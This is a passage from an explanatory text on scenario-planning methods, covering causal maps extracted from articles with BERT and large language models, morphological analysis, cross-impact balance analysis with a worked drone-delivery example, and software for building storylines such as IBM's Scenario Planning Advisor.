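A common score for a rule is its confidence, the share of cases with the first item that also contain the second. Suppose that 200 articles mention charging stations, 400 mention sales, and 120 mention both. The rule "if charging stations, then sales" has a confidence of 120/200 = 0.6, and the reverse rule has a confidence of 120/400 = 0.3. The 0.6 is not a good weight for a causal arrow from charging stations to sales, because the two scores differ only in how many articles mention each concept, which isn't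 evidence of causation. Confidence also can't fall below zero, so it can't show that battery cost *reduces* sales. Kim and colleagues used a fuzzy version, in which an article can contain a concept to some degree, but this only makes the counting finer and doesn't solve either problem.

People therefore had to supply much of the causal reasoning. Davis, Jetter and Giabbanelli (2022) repeated the study with more automation in *Automatically Generating Scenarios from a Text Corpus*, and told a peer reviewer that Kim and colleagues had built their causal map by hand. The earlier map had 15 concepts and 44 links. One category, "tourism", grouped the words "economy", "consumer", "customer" and "growth", on the assumption that consumers drive tourism and that tourism is tied to the economy. This category led to a scenario in which using electric vehicles in tourism created jobs and reduced pollution.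 When Davis and colleagues reconstructed the collection of articles, they found none about tourism. The reconstruction may have missed some, but the scenario could also have come more from the category's label than from the websites.

### A simulated interview about electric cars

Facilitators often build causal maps by asking an expert what causes something, then what causes that, and so on until the expert has nothing to add. Davis, Jetter and Giabbanelli automated this procedure in a tool called SAAM (Scenario Acceleration through Automated Modelling), which used a version of the language model BERT to find the answers in a collection of articles instead of asking an expert.

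Because Kim and colleagues had not published their data, the team went back to the same five websites, including *MIT Technology Review* and FutureTimeline. It used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect only what had been online by March 2016. The opening questions, such as "What hurts the environment?", followed the PESTEL checklist.

BERT picked out the words in the articles that best answered each question. It gave each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1 and recorded the answer's position in the text so that an analyst could look it up. From the sentence "Pollution is a direct cause of a lower standard of living", it would return "pollution" as a cause of lower living standards, perhaps with a score of 0.89. The software could then search for what increases or decreases pollution, and so on for as many rounds as the team wanted.

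The team chose the questions and sources and set three filters. The first dropped answers with low confidence scores. The second merged answers with similar spellings, measured by how many letters must change to turn one into the other. The third removed adjectives, punctuation and other items that make poor names for factors.

Each remaining link received a weight of 1 if the first factor increased the second, and -1 if it decreased it. SAAM thus determined the direction and sign of each link automatically but treated all effects as equally strong. The confidence scores could not measure an effect's strength, because they reflect how clearly a text answers the question, and a text can be very clear about a tiny effect.

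The result had 52 concepts and 110 links. It included useful factors that the earlier map lacked, such as consumer confidence and the raw materials for batteries. It also included "your gas guzzler", "the air" and "aboriginal training", which came from an Australian article about retraining people for jobs in the industry. The team then ran three scenarios and compared them with those of Kim and colleagues:

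| Scenario | Earlier map | SAAM |
|---|---|---|
| Strong economy (tourism in the earlier study) | More jobs, less pollution | Greenhouse gas emissions rise and adoption of electric vehicles falls |
| Battery technology fails to develop | Fewer jobs, a weak economy, more pollution | Fewer jobs and a weak economy, but lower greenhouse gas emissions and more adoption |
| Government withdraws rules and incentives | Lower costs, more safety and energy efficiency | The map never settles |

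The two maps agree on little beyond what happens to jobs and the economy if batteries fail. The 2022 article gives a more favorable account, describing SAAM's results as similar to the earlier ones where the literature agrees and the remaining differences as important gaps that SAAM revealed. Both maps draw on the same five websites, so any match between them shows at most that two methods extracted similar claims from those sites. The team did not compare either map with what happened in the car market.

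Some of SAAM's results seem to be artifacts of the arithmetic. Adoption falls to -0.90 in a good economy and rises to 0.90 in a bad one, and every other factor in the published results also changes sign. This will happen in any map with a symmetrical function like tanh and no other fixed inputs, so the second run adds no information. A real recession doesn't simply reverse the effects of a boom. For example, buyers short of money might put off buying any new car, electric or not.

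The team took the third scenario to mean that consumers would swing between adopting and rejecting electric vehicles, and that regulation therefore deserves special attention. This is possible, but every weight in the map was as strong as the method allows, and weaker weights might have let the map settle.

The 2022 article's own results suggest that scenarios run on a single map can be internally inconsistent, although the article also argues that a single map guarantees consistency. In the battery scenario, the team held "power and mileage limits" at -1, while a separate factor, "*the* power and mileage limits", rose to 0.96. The second filter had failed to merge these two names, which differ by one word, so the scenario contained both fewer limits and more of them. A map can only enforce the consistency of its links, so someone still has to check that its factors are distinct and make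 sense.

### What newer language models have changed

As recently as 2023, Davis and colleagues wrote that "defining causality is still a manual task", despite progress in machine learning. Both electric-vehicle studies are now mainly of historical interest, because general language models can do much of the work that the researchers found difficult.

*Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) outlines how methods for extracting causes from text developed. Early systems searched for cue phrases such as "because" or "leads to". Later systems used neural networks, including versions of BERT, trained to classify whether two parts of a sentence were causally related. Both usually worked on one sentence or a short passage at a time. A large language model can follow an argument across a whole article and identify causal claims that contain no cue phrase, such as "batteries got cheaper,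 and buyers came back".

Panda and colleagues used such models to build complete fuzzy cognitive maps in three steps. The model first lists all the nouns and noun phrases in a text. It then keeps those that can rise or fall and are causally linked to others. Finally, it labels the link between each pair of remaining factors as positive, negative or absent, based on the text, and sets the link's weight from the verb. "Devastates" would presumably get a larger weight than "dampens". *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (2025) describes the same pair-by-pair procedure. In both, the model can quote the passage behind each link so that a person can check it.

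This supplies the link strengths whose absence is the biggest gap in SAAM, although a verb is a weak basis for a number. The step-by-step instructions also matter. When Panda and colleagues simply asked for a map, the models often confused positive with negative links, gave no reasons, and sometimes added links that the text did not mention. The study used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which newer models had already surpassed when the paper appeared, so current systems may need less guidance.

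Their main test was a newspaper essay on ChatGPT by Kissinger and colleagues. Given the same instructions, Gemini produced a map of 15 factors and GPT-4.1 one of 20, with only 11 factors in common. Gemini's map fell into a four-step cycle, which Panda and colleagues interpret as a prediction that generative AI will grow in waves. The essay never mentions waves, but they think its causal claims imply them. On another text, a person's map and Gemini's reached the same cycle in the four factors they shared. That is encouraging, but a team mapping a whole industry would want many more such comparisons.

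Trying to build a map from text has also become cheaper. Kafantaris (2026), in *LLM for the development of FCM*, argues that even a model run locally, such as Qwen2.5-32B, can extract the necessary quantities from text. Hagen, Allein and Potthast (2026), in *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality*, report that smaller models trained specifically to extract causes remain competitive with large language models, particularly on implicit and complex wording.

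Some researchers now leave out the documents altogether. DEMOCRITUS, the system presented in *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models*, prompts a language model to produce causal statements from what it has already learned, and joins thousands of them into one large network. This avoids the need to choose sources, but it leaves analysts no source passage to check. If the parcel company found a link from drone noise to house prices in such a network, it could not tell whether the claim came from an economist or a blog post.

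### Causes in the world and causes in a text

Even with better extraction, co-occurrence does not establish causation. Articles may mention charging points and electric car sales together because annual reviews of the industry cover both. Even if the two do rise together, companies may be building charging points where people already own electric cars, in which case the arrow should run from sales to charging points. Language models can make a related mistake by treating an event as a cause merely because it came first. According to *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have built a test for this mistake, called ExpliCa.

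Even a model without these errors shows only what the author believes. If an article states that charging points drive sales, a perfect extraction system will draw an arrow from charging points to sales, whether or not the author is right. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare similar towns that did and did not build charging points. The problem is worse for the futurist websites that Kim and colleagues used, because they often described events that had not happened yet, so nobody could have measured them.

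Hagen and colleagues account for this limit by storing each causal link as a particular source's claim that A causes B, or that A does *not* cause B. They extracted 198,641 of these links from 807,335 titles of posts on r/science, a Reddit forum for research news. They note that most earlier collections left out the denials, and that models trained without them tend to misclassify denials as causal claims. Either problem would make a disputed effect look settled on a causal map.

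They also try to keep the conditions attached to a claim. One title reported that eating peanuts in infancy may prevent peanut allergy. Without "in infancy", the claim would be dangerous advice for anyone who already has the allergy. SAAM's short labels had lost context in the same way.

Keeping the disagreements matters when a team runs its map. In the electric-car example, higher sales made batteries cheaper through mass production. Another writer might argue that higher sales make them more expensive, because manufacturers compete for scarce lithium. Changing that one weight from -0.5 to 0.5 lowers the final value for sales from 0.68 to 0.42 and turns the fall in battery cost into a rise of 0.21. Panda and colleagues combine maps from different sources by averaging their weights. An equal average of these two weights would be zero, so the combined map would show no change in battery cost,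 although both writers expect one. A scenario team would do better to run the map both ways and treat the effect of sales on battery cost as an uncertainty with two projections.

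## Choosing combinations of drivers that fit together

Treating a disputed effect as another uncertainty keeps the disagreement visible, but it gives the scenario team more combinations to consider. Five drivers with three projections each gave 243 combinations, and ten give 3¹⁰ = 59,049. At one minute each, a team would need about 25 working weeks to read them all. Much of that time would go to combinations that contradict themselves, such as a city where regulators have grounded every drone and drones carry most of the parcels.

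The two-axis method avoids this problem by varying only two drivers and leaving the writer to fit the others around them. Analysts who want to vary all ten drivers can instead judge how well their projections fit together, one pair of drivers at a time. Ten drivers form 45 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of projections, which makes 405 judgements. An eleventh driver would triple the number of full combinations to 177,147 but add only 90 judgements.

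### Ruling out impossible pairs

The simplest way to use such judgements is morphological analysis. The Swiss-American astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised its general form and applied it to subjects ranging from astronomy to technological forecasting. He called it "totality research" because it starts from every possible solution to a problem. The analyst lists the problem's parameters and their possible values in a table called a morphological box. A configuration combines one value from each parameter. The analyst then checks every pair of values and discards configurations that contain an impossible pair.

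Johansen (2018), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, describes how a group at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment used the method to help plan the country's armed forces. The group wanted a set of scenarios that covered every external threat to Norway. It asked who might pose a threat, what they would want, how they would go about it, and what they would need:

| Parameter | Values |
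|---|---|
| Actor | State; network; business enterprise; individuals |
| Goal | Regime change; political concessions; military exercises or intelligence gathering; economic gain |
| Method | Military control of the whole territory; control of parts of it; denial of access; symbolic use of force; peacetime operations; attacks on infrastructure or population; economic force; crime |
| Means | Large-scale military force; limited military force; large-scale non-military force; limited non-military force; economic sanctions; other means |

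This box has 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 configurations but only 176 pairs of values. The group marked each pair as consistent or inconsistent, which left 12 configurations. One was a business enterprise that commits crimes for economic gain. The group then merged the 12 into six classes of scenario: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and military peacetime operations.

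Some exclusions were matters of judgement. The group marked "state" and "military control of the whole territory" as inconsistent, although states have conquered other states throughout history. It could identify only Russia as a candidate, and concluded that Russia could not, then or in the foreseeable future, build up the necessary forces before Norway and NATO responded. Because the group assumed that regime change required control of the whole country, it also excluded all 192 configurations with that goal.

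Johansen allows for this by defining consistency in two ways. A configuration fails if its concepts contradict each other or if it rests on assumptions that are impossible or highly improbable in practice. The second test is in tension with Johansen's main argument for the method. Wars are rare and escalate unpredictably, so scenarios built from trends and causal chains tend to miss them, whereas a morphological box includes extreme outcomes from the start. If analysts delete those extremes as improbable, they lose much of that advantage. The method still leaves a record of each deletion, and Johansen recommends changing doubtful judgements to see which scenarios return.

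The institute has revised its scenarios several times since. The latest revision, *Scenario classes for force structure planning* (Johansen, 2022), started from a smaller box of 324 configurations, kept 32 and grouped them into nine classes. The new classes included unconventional warfare, influence operations and "economic positioning", and criminality no longer had its own class. The number of configurations kept therefore depends heavily on how analysts divide up the subject.

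Checking pairs does not catch every contradiction. Suppose a city's electricity grid can support any two of three projects, but not all three: a drone depot, a fleet of electric vans and a new tram line. Each pair is possible, so all three together pass a pairwise check, and someone has to read the whole scenario to notice the problem.

Checking pairs for consistency can be useful even before any scenarios emerge. Ritchey (2015) points out in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that it also tests whether the concepts are clear. Two people who disagree about whether "loose rules" can go with "high safety" may mean different things by "loose". Once the inconsistent pairs are gone, a computer can also answer conditional questions, such as which projections remain possible if the rules are strict.

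Many German scenario teams grade each pair of projections from 1 (totally inconsistent) to 5 (fitting together very well). This separates good combinations from merely possible ones. But the scores are symmetrical, so a 5 for strict rules and slow uptake does not show whether the rules are holding back uptake or slow uptake has some other cause.

### From probabilities to scores

The first cross-impact analyses, which Gordon and Hayward published in 1968, used probabilities to capture the strength and direction of influences between events. Panula-Ontto's doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic Logics in Foresight*, explains how they worked. Experts gave each future event an initial probability and estimated what it would become if each of the other events happened. A computer took the events in random order, decided by chance whether each one occurred, and updated the probabilities of the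 others after each result. Suppose experts give strict rules a 50% chance, rising to 80% if a drone crashes. A crash then multiplies the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. If earlier events had lowered the chance of strict rules to 20%, a crash would bring it back to 50%. After many runs, the share in which an event occurred became its revised probability.

The experts' numbers also had to be consistent with the laws of probability. If strict rules are 50% likely overall and a crash is 80% likely, the chance of strict rules after a crash cannot exceed 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, so the example's 80% estimate for that chance would be impossible. SMIC, a later method associated with the French futurist Michel Godet, corrected such numbers automatically. But Godet recommended using no more than six events, which is few for a study of a whole industry.

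Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balance analysis in 2001 to avoid these difficulties. In *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2009) notes that critics of the older methods often consider expert judgements a poor basis for complex quantitative calculations. His method uses scores instead of probabilities and little more than addition.

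### Cross-impact balance analysis

Experts score how strongly each state of one driver promotes or restricts each state of another, usually on a scale from -3 to +3. Users of the method call the drivers "descriptors".

Suppose the parcel company considers three drivers with two states each: safety rules (strict or loose), public trust in drones (high or low) and uptake by shoppers (fast or slow). "Strict" here means demanding safety certification, not a separate pilot for every aircraft, so drones can still be profitable under strict rules. The company's experts give these scores:

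| Influence of | On strict rules | On high trust | On fast uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | – | +2 | -1 |
| Loose rules | – | -1 | +1 |
| High trust | -1 | – | +3 |
| Low trust | +1 | – | -2 |
| Fast uptake | +2 | +1 | – |
| Slow uptake | -2 | -1 | – |

The other state of each driver gets the opposite score. Strict rules, for example, score +2 for high trust and -2 for low trust. These experts think that strict rules reassure the public but slow the business down a little, and that a rush of new drones presses regulators to tighten the rules.

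In any scenario, the balance of a state is the sum of the scores it receives from the chosen states of all the other drivers. For state l of driver j, this is

θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), summed over every driver i except j

Here zᵢ is the chosen state of driver i, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score it gives to state l of driver j. A scenario is consistent if, for every driver j, θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l) for every state l of that driver, so each chosen state must have the highest balance within its driver, with ties allowed.

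One scenario combines strict rules, high trust and fast uptake. Strict rules receive -1 from high trust and +2 from fast uptake, a balance of +1. Loose rules receive the opposite, -1, so strict rules have the higher balance. High trust receives 2 + 1 = +3, and fast uptake receives -1 + 3 = +2. The scenario is consistent because each chosen state has the highest balance for its driver.

The table below gives the same calculation for all eight combinations. A positive balance favours the state named at the top of the column, a negative one favours its opposite, and a zero means either state is acceptable.

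| Rules, trust, uptake | Strict rules | High trust | Fast uptake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, high, fast | +1 | +3 | +2 | **Consistent** |
| Strict, high, slow | -3 | +1 | +2 | Rules and uptake fail |
| Strict, low, fast | +3 | +3 | -3 | Trust and uptake fail |
| Strict, low, slow | -1 | +1 | -3 | Rules and trust fail |
| Loose, high, fast | +1 | 0 | +4 | Rules fail |
| Loose, high, slow | -3 | -2 | +4 | Trust and uptake fail |
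| Loose, low, fast | +3 | 0 | -1 | Rules and uptake fail |
| Loose, low, slow | -1 | -2 | -1 | **Consistent** |

Two scenarios remain. In one, strict rules make people trust drones, so more people use them, and the growing traffic keeps regulators strict. In the other, few people use drones, so regulators have little reason to act, and without strict rules the public remains wary. The experts scored only pairs of drivers, and combining those scores produced both self-reinforcing patterns.

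The result can depend on a single score. Suppose an expert argues that people will order by drone whether or not they trust the technology, as long as it is cheap, and the team changes the effect of low trust on fast uptake from -2 to 0. In the scenario with loose rules, low trust and slow uptake, fast uptake now has a balance of 1 + 0 = +1. Slow uptake is no longer the best-supported state, so the scenario is removed. No other combination replaces it, and the company is left with only one scenario, in which drones succeed. A change to -1 would have produced a tie and kept the scenario.

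Weimer-Jehle illustrates the method with five people who influence each other's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree while Ray, Helen and Tom disagree. Ray takes the opposite view to Max, Helen follows Ray, and Tom thinks highly of Helen, so Tom and Ray end up on the same side in both scenarios, although neither influences the other directly. The reverse, with Nancy and Max against and the others in favour, is not consistent. Nancy listens to Helen only when Helen agrees with something, so Helen would win Nancy over, and Nancy would then win over Max.

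### Where the scores come from

With ten drivers and three projections each, a complete matrix has 90 × 9 = 810 scores, twice as many as a symmetrical assessment, because each pair of drivers is scored in both directions. Weimer-Jehle's textbook on the method, *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (2023), covers several ways to obtain the scores, including literature reviews, questionnaires, interviews and workshops. Experts don't have to agree on absolute values, since only the differences within a row matter. For example, adding 1 to every score in the row for the influence of strict rules on trust would change nothing. Weimer-Jehle recommends scores that sum to zero within each row, because anything that promotes one state restricts the alternatives.

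Scoring pairs of driver states requires far fewer numbers from experts than specifying a full set of probabilities. Panula-Ontto compares cross-impact methods with Bayesian networks, which can record the probability of each state of a driver for every combination of its causes' states. A four-state driver with five four-state causes would require 4,096 probabilities, while cross-impact balance analysis needs 5 × 16 = 80 scores. Panula-Ontto argues that the difference matters because experts have limited time, and the more numbers they must supply, the less they can discuss how the system works.

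This saving makes joint effects harder to represent. In one of Panula-Ontto's examples, an event has a 5% chance if one of three causes is present, 12.5% if two are, and 99% if all three are. Separate scores for each cause cannot properly capture that jump. Panula-Ontto's method, AXIOM, lets analysts attach an effect to several causes at once. It also lets them put drivers in order, so that a policy takes effect before its results appear. The software generates a large sample of possible worlds and counts how often each state occurs, which reintroduces the probabilities that Weimer-Jehle wanted to avoid.

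EXIT, another of Panula-Ontto's methods, uses pairwise scores to find which factors have the most influence once indirect effects are included. It multiplies the scores along each causal chain and adds the results. In an illustration with invented scores, higher electricity prices encourage wind and solar power directly (+3/4). They also make governments less willing to subsidise renewables (-3/4), and subsidies encourage wind and solar power (+3/4). The total effect is 3/4 - (3/4 × 3/4) = 3/16, a quarter of the direct effect. In *Cross-impact analysis of Finnish electricity*, Panula-Ontto, Luukkanen and colleagues (2018) applied EXIT to Finland's power system, where more renewable energy makes it harder to balance supply and demand. EXIT only ranks influences, so a team would still need another method to put scenarios together.

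Scores that are easy to obtain can still be poor. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, point out that scenario teams usually rely on small, hand-picked groups, dominant members can sway the outcome, and few teams document dissent. Averaging can hide that dissent, as it does in causal maps. If one of the parcel company's experts scores the effect of low trust on fast uptake at -2 and another scores it at 0, the average is -1, and the scenario with slow uptake is kept because of a tie, even though one expert's scores rule it out.

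### Picking the final few

A large matrix may leave dozens of consistent scenarios, too many for a board to read. Analysts in the consistency-based school typically choose three to five, according to *Improving Scenario-Technique by a Semi-Automatized Consistency Assessment* (Gräßler, Scholle and Thiele, 2020). They use clustering and search algorithms to find scenarios that are consistent and stable and that differ from each other. The scenarios must be chosen for difference as well as consistency because the highest-scoring ones are often nearly identical.

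One way to enforce variety is to start with the most consistent scenario and then repeatedly add the one that differs in the most drivers from those already chosen. The parcel company's two surviving scenarios differ in all three drivers, so it would keep both. However, two opposite scenarios, one in which everything goes well for drones and one in which nothing does, test a decision only in a limited way. Weimer-Jehle's textbook treats such "bipolar" results as a practical problem and describes remedies.

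Another way to keep the set small is to reduce the number of drivers before combining them. In *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices*, Broll and Blumberg began with many possible drivers of the energy system, identified a few key external ones, and derived four consistent scenarios up to 2050. This limits the experts' workload, but much of the selection then takes place before anyone checks for consistency.

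### Filling in the matrix by machine

Because this work requires so many judgements, researchers have tried to automate them. In 2009 Dönitz developed the "Consistency Accelerator", which uses a neural network and fuzzy logic to estimate missing values from the ones a person has already entered. It estimates how well two things fit together from how well each fits with a third. For example, if a rise in the impact of climate change fits with both more extreme weather and more public fear of it, then more extreme weather probably fits with more fear. This inference is reasonable but can be wrong, since two things can each fit with a third without fitting with each other.

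Gräßler and colleagues tried to improve on this with data from a student exercise about the market for extreme-weather services. The exercise had 16 drivers, most with three projections. Each student or team filled in a consistency matrix, which requires 948 values by the method's formula. After removing duplicates from the same teams, the researchers had 56 matrices. They noticed that the nine values linking two drivers usually followed one of a few patterns, such as "both rise together" or "one rises as the other falls". They defined six patterns and trained a neural network to recognise them. Rules derived from the triangles then filled the gaps.

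With a quarter of the patterns already in place, the rules filled in 45.27% of the missing ones correctly. Supplying more patterns by hand improved this only slightly. The rules did better than always guessing the most common pattern, which would have been right about 22% of the time. But a matrix with 16 drivers has 120 patterns. If someone filled in 30 of them, the rules would get about 41 of the other 90 right and 49 wrong, and the person wouldn't know which were which. The test was also generous, because the researchers checked the rules against the same collection of matrices they had derived them from. "Correct" meant only that the rules matched what the students had entered.

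Language models can supply the judgements without any examples from the user. Ross and Ross had one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, simulate a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition to 2050. The panel chose 15 drivers with three states each, which gives more than 14 million combinations, and scored all 1,890 influences between their states. It also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. The software then varied the scores at random in repeated runs, with larger variations where confidence was low. Most human workshops don't have time to treat uncertainty this well. Readers can also look up the reason for any score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words.

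The simulated experts were instructed to argue and not to agree too quickly, but all five came from a single model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different training and experience. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert, which would help somewhat. They also note that a scenario can pass the consistency test and still fail to make a coherent story.

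### Stable worlds and transitions

Critics object that consistency favours stable, familiar worlds, although the most important moments for a decision may come when things are changing. In the parcel company's example, the combination of loose rules, high trust and fast uptake failed only because fast uptake creates pressure for stricter rules. Yet that combination describes well a new technology that spreads before regulators respond, as electric scooters did in many cities. The scores record the pressure but not how long regulators take to respond. If they took five years, the company would spend half of its ten-year horizon in a world that the method had discarded.

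Supporters of the method accept part of this criticism. Ross and Ross acknowledge that it looks for states in which the system settles, and that it would need fundamental extensions to model a break between one regime and another. The textbook lists the assumption of stable trends as one of the method's limitations. Salo and colleagues raised a further problem in 2022: consistency rules can leave very few scenarios or none, and do not guarantee a cautious estimate of risk.

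The complaint about familiar worlds is less convincing, because a consistent scenario has to agree with the experts' scores but need not resemble the present. Checking every combination may even turn up one that none of the participants would have proposed. Familiarity is more likely to come from the scores. Experts who have only seen trust follow regulation will score it that way, and every scenario will reflect that assumption.

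A team can recover some of the lost transitions by keeping combinations that are only slightly inconsistent. Weimer-Jehle measures inconsistency as the gap between the balance of a driver's chosen state and that of its best alternative. The gap is 2 for loose rules, high trust and fast uptake, and affects only one driver. For loose rules, low trust and fast uptake, it is 6. The parcel company could reasonably keep the first combination as a temporary one and drop the second.

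Defenders of the method have also extended it to cover change over time. In *How to deal with non-linear pathways towards energy futures*, Vögele, Poganietz and Mayer (2019) objected that energy scenarios used for policy advice tend to extend trends in a straight line. They used cross-impact balances to build non-linear pathways. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) also adapts the method to more than one period.

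However, the scores do not determine the route from one state to another. Weimer-Jehle describes several procedures for correcting an inconsistent scenario step by step, and these can take different routes. In the version of the example in which low trust no longer slows uptake, the city might start with loose rules, low trust and slow uptake. If the software changes only the most inconsistent driver each time, uptake becomes fast, then rules become strict, then trust rises. If it changes all the inconsistent drivers at once, the rules go from loose to strict, back to loose and then to strict again. Both procedures end at the same consistent scenario.

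Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, used the matrix from the simulated German panel to study pathways that need not be consistent at every stage. In one set of 500 runs, Ross added a strong shock in 2030 and measured how far each pathway was from consistency in each period. On average, 43% of the periods were inconsistent, partly because the software limited the number of corrections in each period, whether or not the scenario had settled. In another set, Ross applied random shocks and varied the scores, with more variation in later periods. Of these 500 pathways, 14 (2.8%) ended with high emissions, an outcome that was almost absent from the other runs and that a team using only the panel's central scores could easily have missed.

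Ross warns against reading too much into such pathways, which are expert judgements projected through time, not a tested model of how an economy adjusts. Here a language model supplied the judgements, so the 2.8% is not an estimate of the chance that Germany will miss its climate targets.

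## Building and checking storylines in software

Ross's simulated pathways give the state of every driver in each period, but they contain no events. For example, they show uptake becoming fast and rules becoming strict, but nobody launches a service or passes a law. A consistent combination from cross-impact balance analysis gives even less detail, because it includes only the drivers' final states.

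The parcel company's city could reach strict rules, high trust and fast uptake by different routes. In one storyline, a drone falls on a playground in 2028, the regulator grounds every fleet for a year, and operators return with certified aircraft that people trust. In another, nobody gets hurt, but the largest operator lobbies for certification to keep small rivals out. By 2036 all three drivers are the same in both storylines. But a company that opened its depots in 2027 loses a year's income in the first and, if it can afford the certificates, gains a protected market in the second.

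The path also affects plausibility, which Davis and colleagues describe as the existence of a conceivable path from the present to the scenario. A consistency score cannot establish that such a path exists. Engineers in Japan have tried to make these paths explicit by storing the reasoning behind stories that people write. Computer scientists at IBM, and later in Scotland, went further and used software to assemble the sequence of events.

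### Storing the reasoning behind a story

A written scenario mixes assumptions, causal claims and model results in the same prose. A reader who reads "carbon emissions fall by a third" often can't tell whether the figure came from a simulation, or what oil price the simulation assumed. Mizuno, Kishita and colleagues (2009), in *Structural Description Method of the Sustainable Society Scenarios for Scenario Design*, complained that scenario texts leave out this information, which makes them hard to reuse.

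Their remedy is to store the scenario as a graph, a network of labelled nodes and links, alongside the text. Kishita, Mizuno and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to sustainable futures in *Scenario structuring methodology for computer-aided scenario design*. In their review of text mining, Davis and colleagues summarised the paper as storing manually created scenarios in databases for reuse. They excluded it because people, not text-mining software, produced the content.

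Mizuno, Kishita and colleagues (2011), in *Designing Sustainable Society Scenarios Using Forecasting*, explain how an earlier version worked. It belonged to a larger system called the Sustainable Society Scenario (3S) Simulator, and had separate editors for setting the problem, drawing a causal network, outlining storylines and writing the text. It stored each scenario on four levels:

| Level | What it holds | Example |
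|---|---|---|
| Scenario | How the alternative stories relate to each other | Two futures for Japanese cities |
| Expression | The statements in a story and the links between them | Roads are narrow, so mid-sized cars are of little use |
| Word | Factors and the causal links between them, marked positive, negative or unspecified | Compact cities reduce the need for cars |
| Data | Links between the text and any simulation | The model run behind an emissions figure |

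Another type of link, called "deploy", connects a factor in the causal network to the statement the writers based on it, so readers can trace a claim in the story back to that factor.

Three students in the research group tested the system by writing scenarios about electric cars in Japan up to 2030. They began with 20 factors and had to choose one to vary. The students estimated each factor's uncertainty, and the software calculated the factor's impact on car companies. It started at the car companies and worked backwards through the network, dividing each factor's importance among its causes according to the weights of the links. Multiplying impact by uncertainty put global political cooperation first, with 12.8, followed by economic cooperation (12.4), energy supply for vehicles (7.0) and the form of cities (5.2).

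The students chose the form of cities, which had ranked fourth, because they judged that it would most affect how people use cars. This was reasonable, and Mizuno and colleagues intend the ranking only to support a subjective decision. But the most consequential step in the exercise therefore depended little on the calculation.

In the first of the two resulting stories, people concentrate in metropolitan areas of ten million, use cars much as they do now and gradually replace petrol models with electric ones. In the second, Japan has many compact cities of 300,000 people. Families own several tiny, slow electric cars, half of all cars are electric by 2030, and emissions are lower than in the first story even though there are more cars.

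The graph shows how the students arrived at the tiny cars. Many cities become compact; compact cities are dense, so their roads are narrow; mid-sized cars are of little use on narrow roads; therefore all electric cars in this scenario are small. In the published extract, each of the three links is labelled "logical jump", which the team used when one statement did not follow firmly from another. The first jump is especially doubtful, since many dense cities have wide avenues. In ordinary prose, a "so" or "therefore" would have made these steps look stronger than they were.

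Mizuno and colleagues assessed the system by counting how many statements in the students' two stories they could trace to the causal network. They traced 94 of 104 in one story (90%) and 103 of 113 in the other (91%). The rest came from outside literature that the students used to estimate emissions and car numbers. Because the students wrote with the network as their guide, the high percentages mainly show that they followed the procedure. Mizuno and colleagues did not compare them with a team that wrote without the software. They acknowledge that the method can't make a scenario insightful, and that it is poorly suited to futures very different from today because it starts from a map of the present.

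The group later used the simulator with members of the public. For *Computer‐aided scenario design using participatory backcasting*, Kishita, Masuda and colleagues (2023) held three workshops in which residents of Toyama, Japan, worked backwards from futures they wanted. The workshops produced two scenarios, and the graph divides their logic into five blocks: the problem, the subgoals, the measures for reaching them, verification and conclusions. Kishita and colleagues argue that this makes the scenarios easier to verify and reuse. For instance, it could help a council notice that an important subgoal depends on a single measure. Kishita (2025) recommends this kind of check in *Scenario Design Methodology for Sustainable Society*, arguing that evaluation should prioritize the conditions and bottlenecks that decide whether a goal is achievable over numerical accuracy.

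The main drawback is the labour. In *自然言語処理の応用による持続可能な社会シナリオの構造化支援*, a conference paper on using language processing to help with the work, Kishita, Umeda and a co-author call the method very time-consuming because people have to read each scenario in depth. The labels also depend on the judgement of the people who apply them. If the students had marked their three jumps as firm conclusions, the graph would have looked more convincing without the argument being any stronger. Recording one path also does not reveal others that the writers did not consider.

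### IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor

Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A planner for a warehouse robot, for example, might find that the robot has to move one crate before it can reach another. The same technique can assemble scenarios if someone describes the world as a list of facts and a list of events that change those facts.

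IBM researchers led by Shirin Sohrabi used planning in this way for the Scenario Planning Advisor, a tool for managing business risks described in papers from 2018 onwards. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the researchers collected analysts' views on what causes what and how likely each development is, then converted the likelihoods into scores, with lower scores for more likely events. The sequence with the lowest total is therefore the most likely explanation of the risks the company has observed. The software finds many sequences with low totals and groups similar ones into scenarios.

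This gives users some idea of likelihood, which the two-axis method does not, although the numbers are still analysts' estimates. Ranking by likelihood also favours familiar futures. Abdelwahed and colleagues also object that the tool has no test for whether a whole sequence deserves to count as a scenario. The tool groups similar sequences, but a sequence it ranks as likely can still be irrelevant to the company's decision or only repeat what its managers already expect.

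### How Polyscene builds a scenario

Abdelwahed and colleagues designed a program, Polyscene, to apply such a test. It looks for every outcome that a limited number of events can bring about and rejects sequences that break rules based on the usual quality criteria for scenarios. It does not use likelihoods or aim at a particular goal.

They illustrate the program with a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise. Shell's actual scenarios concerned oil supply and producers' revenues, while this version includes a war and an embargo because both happened in 1973. The example therefore shows how the program works but can't show that it would have helped Shell.

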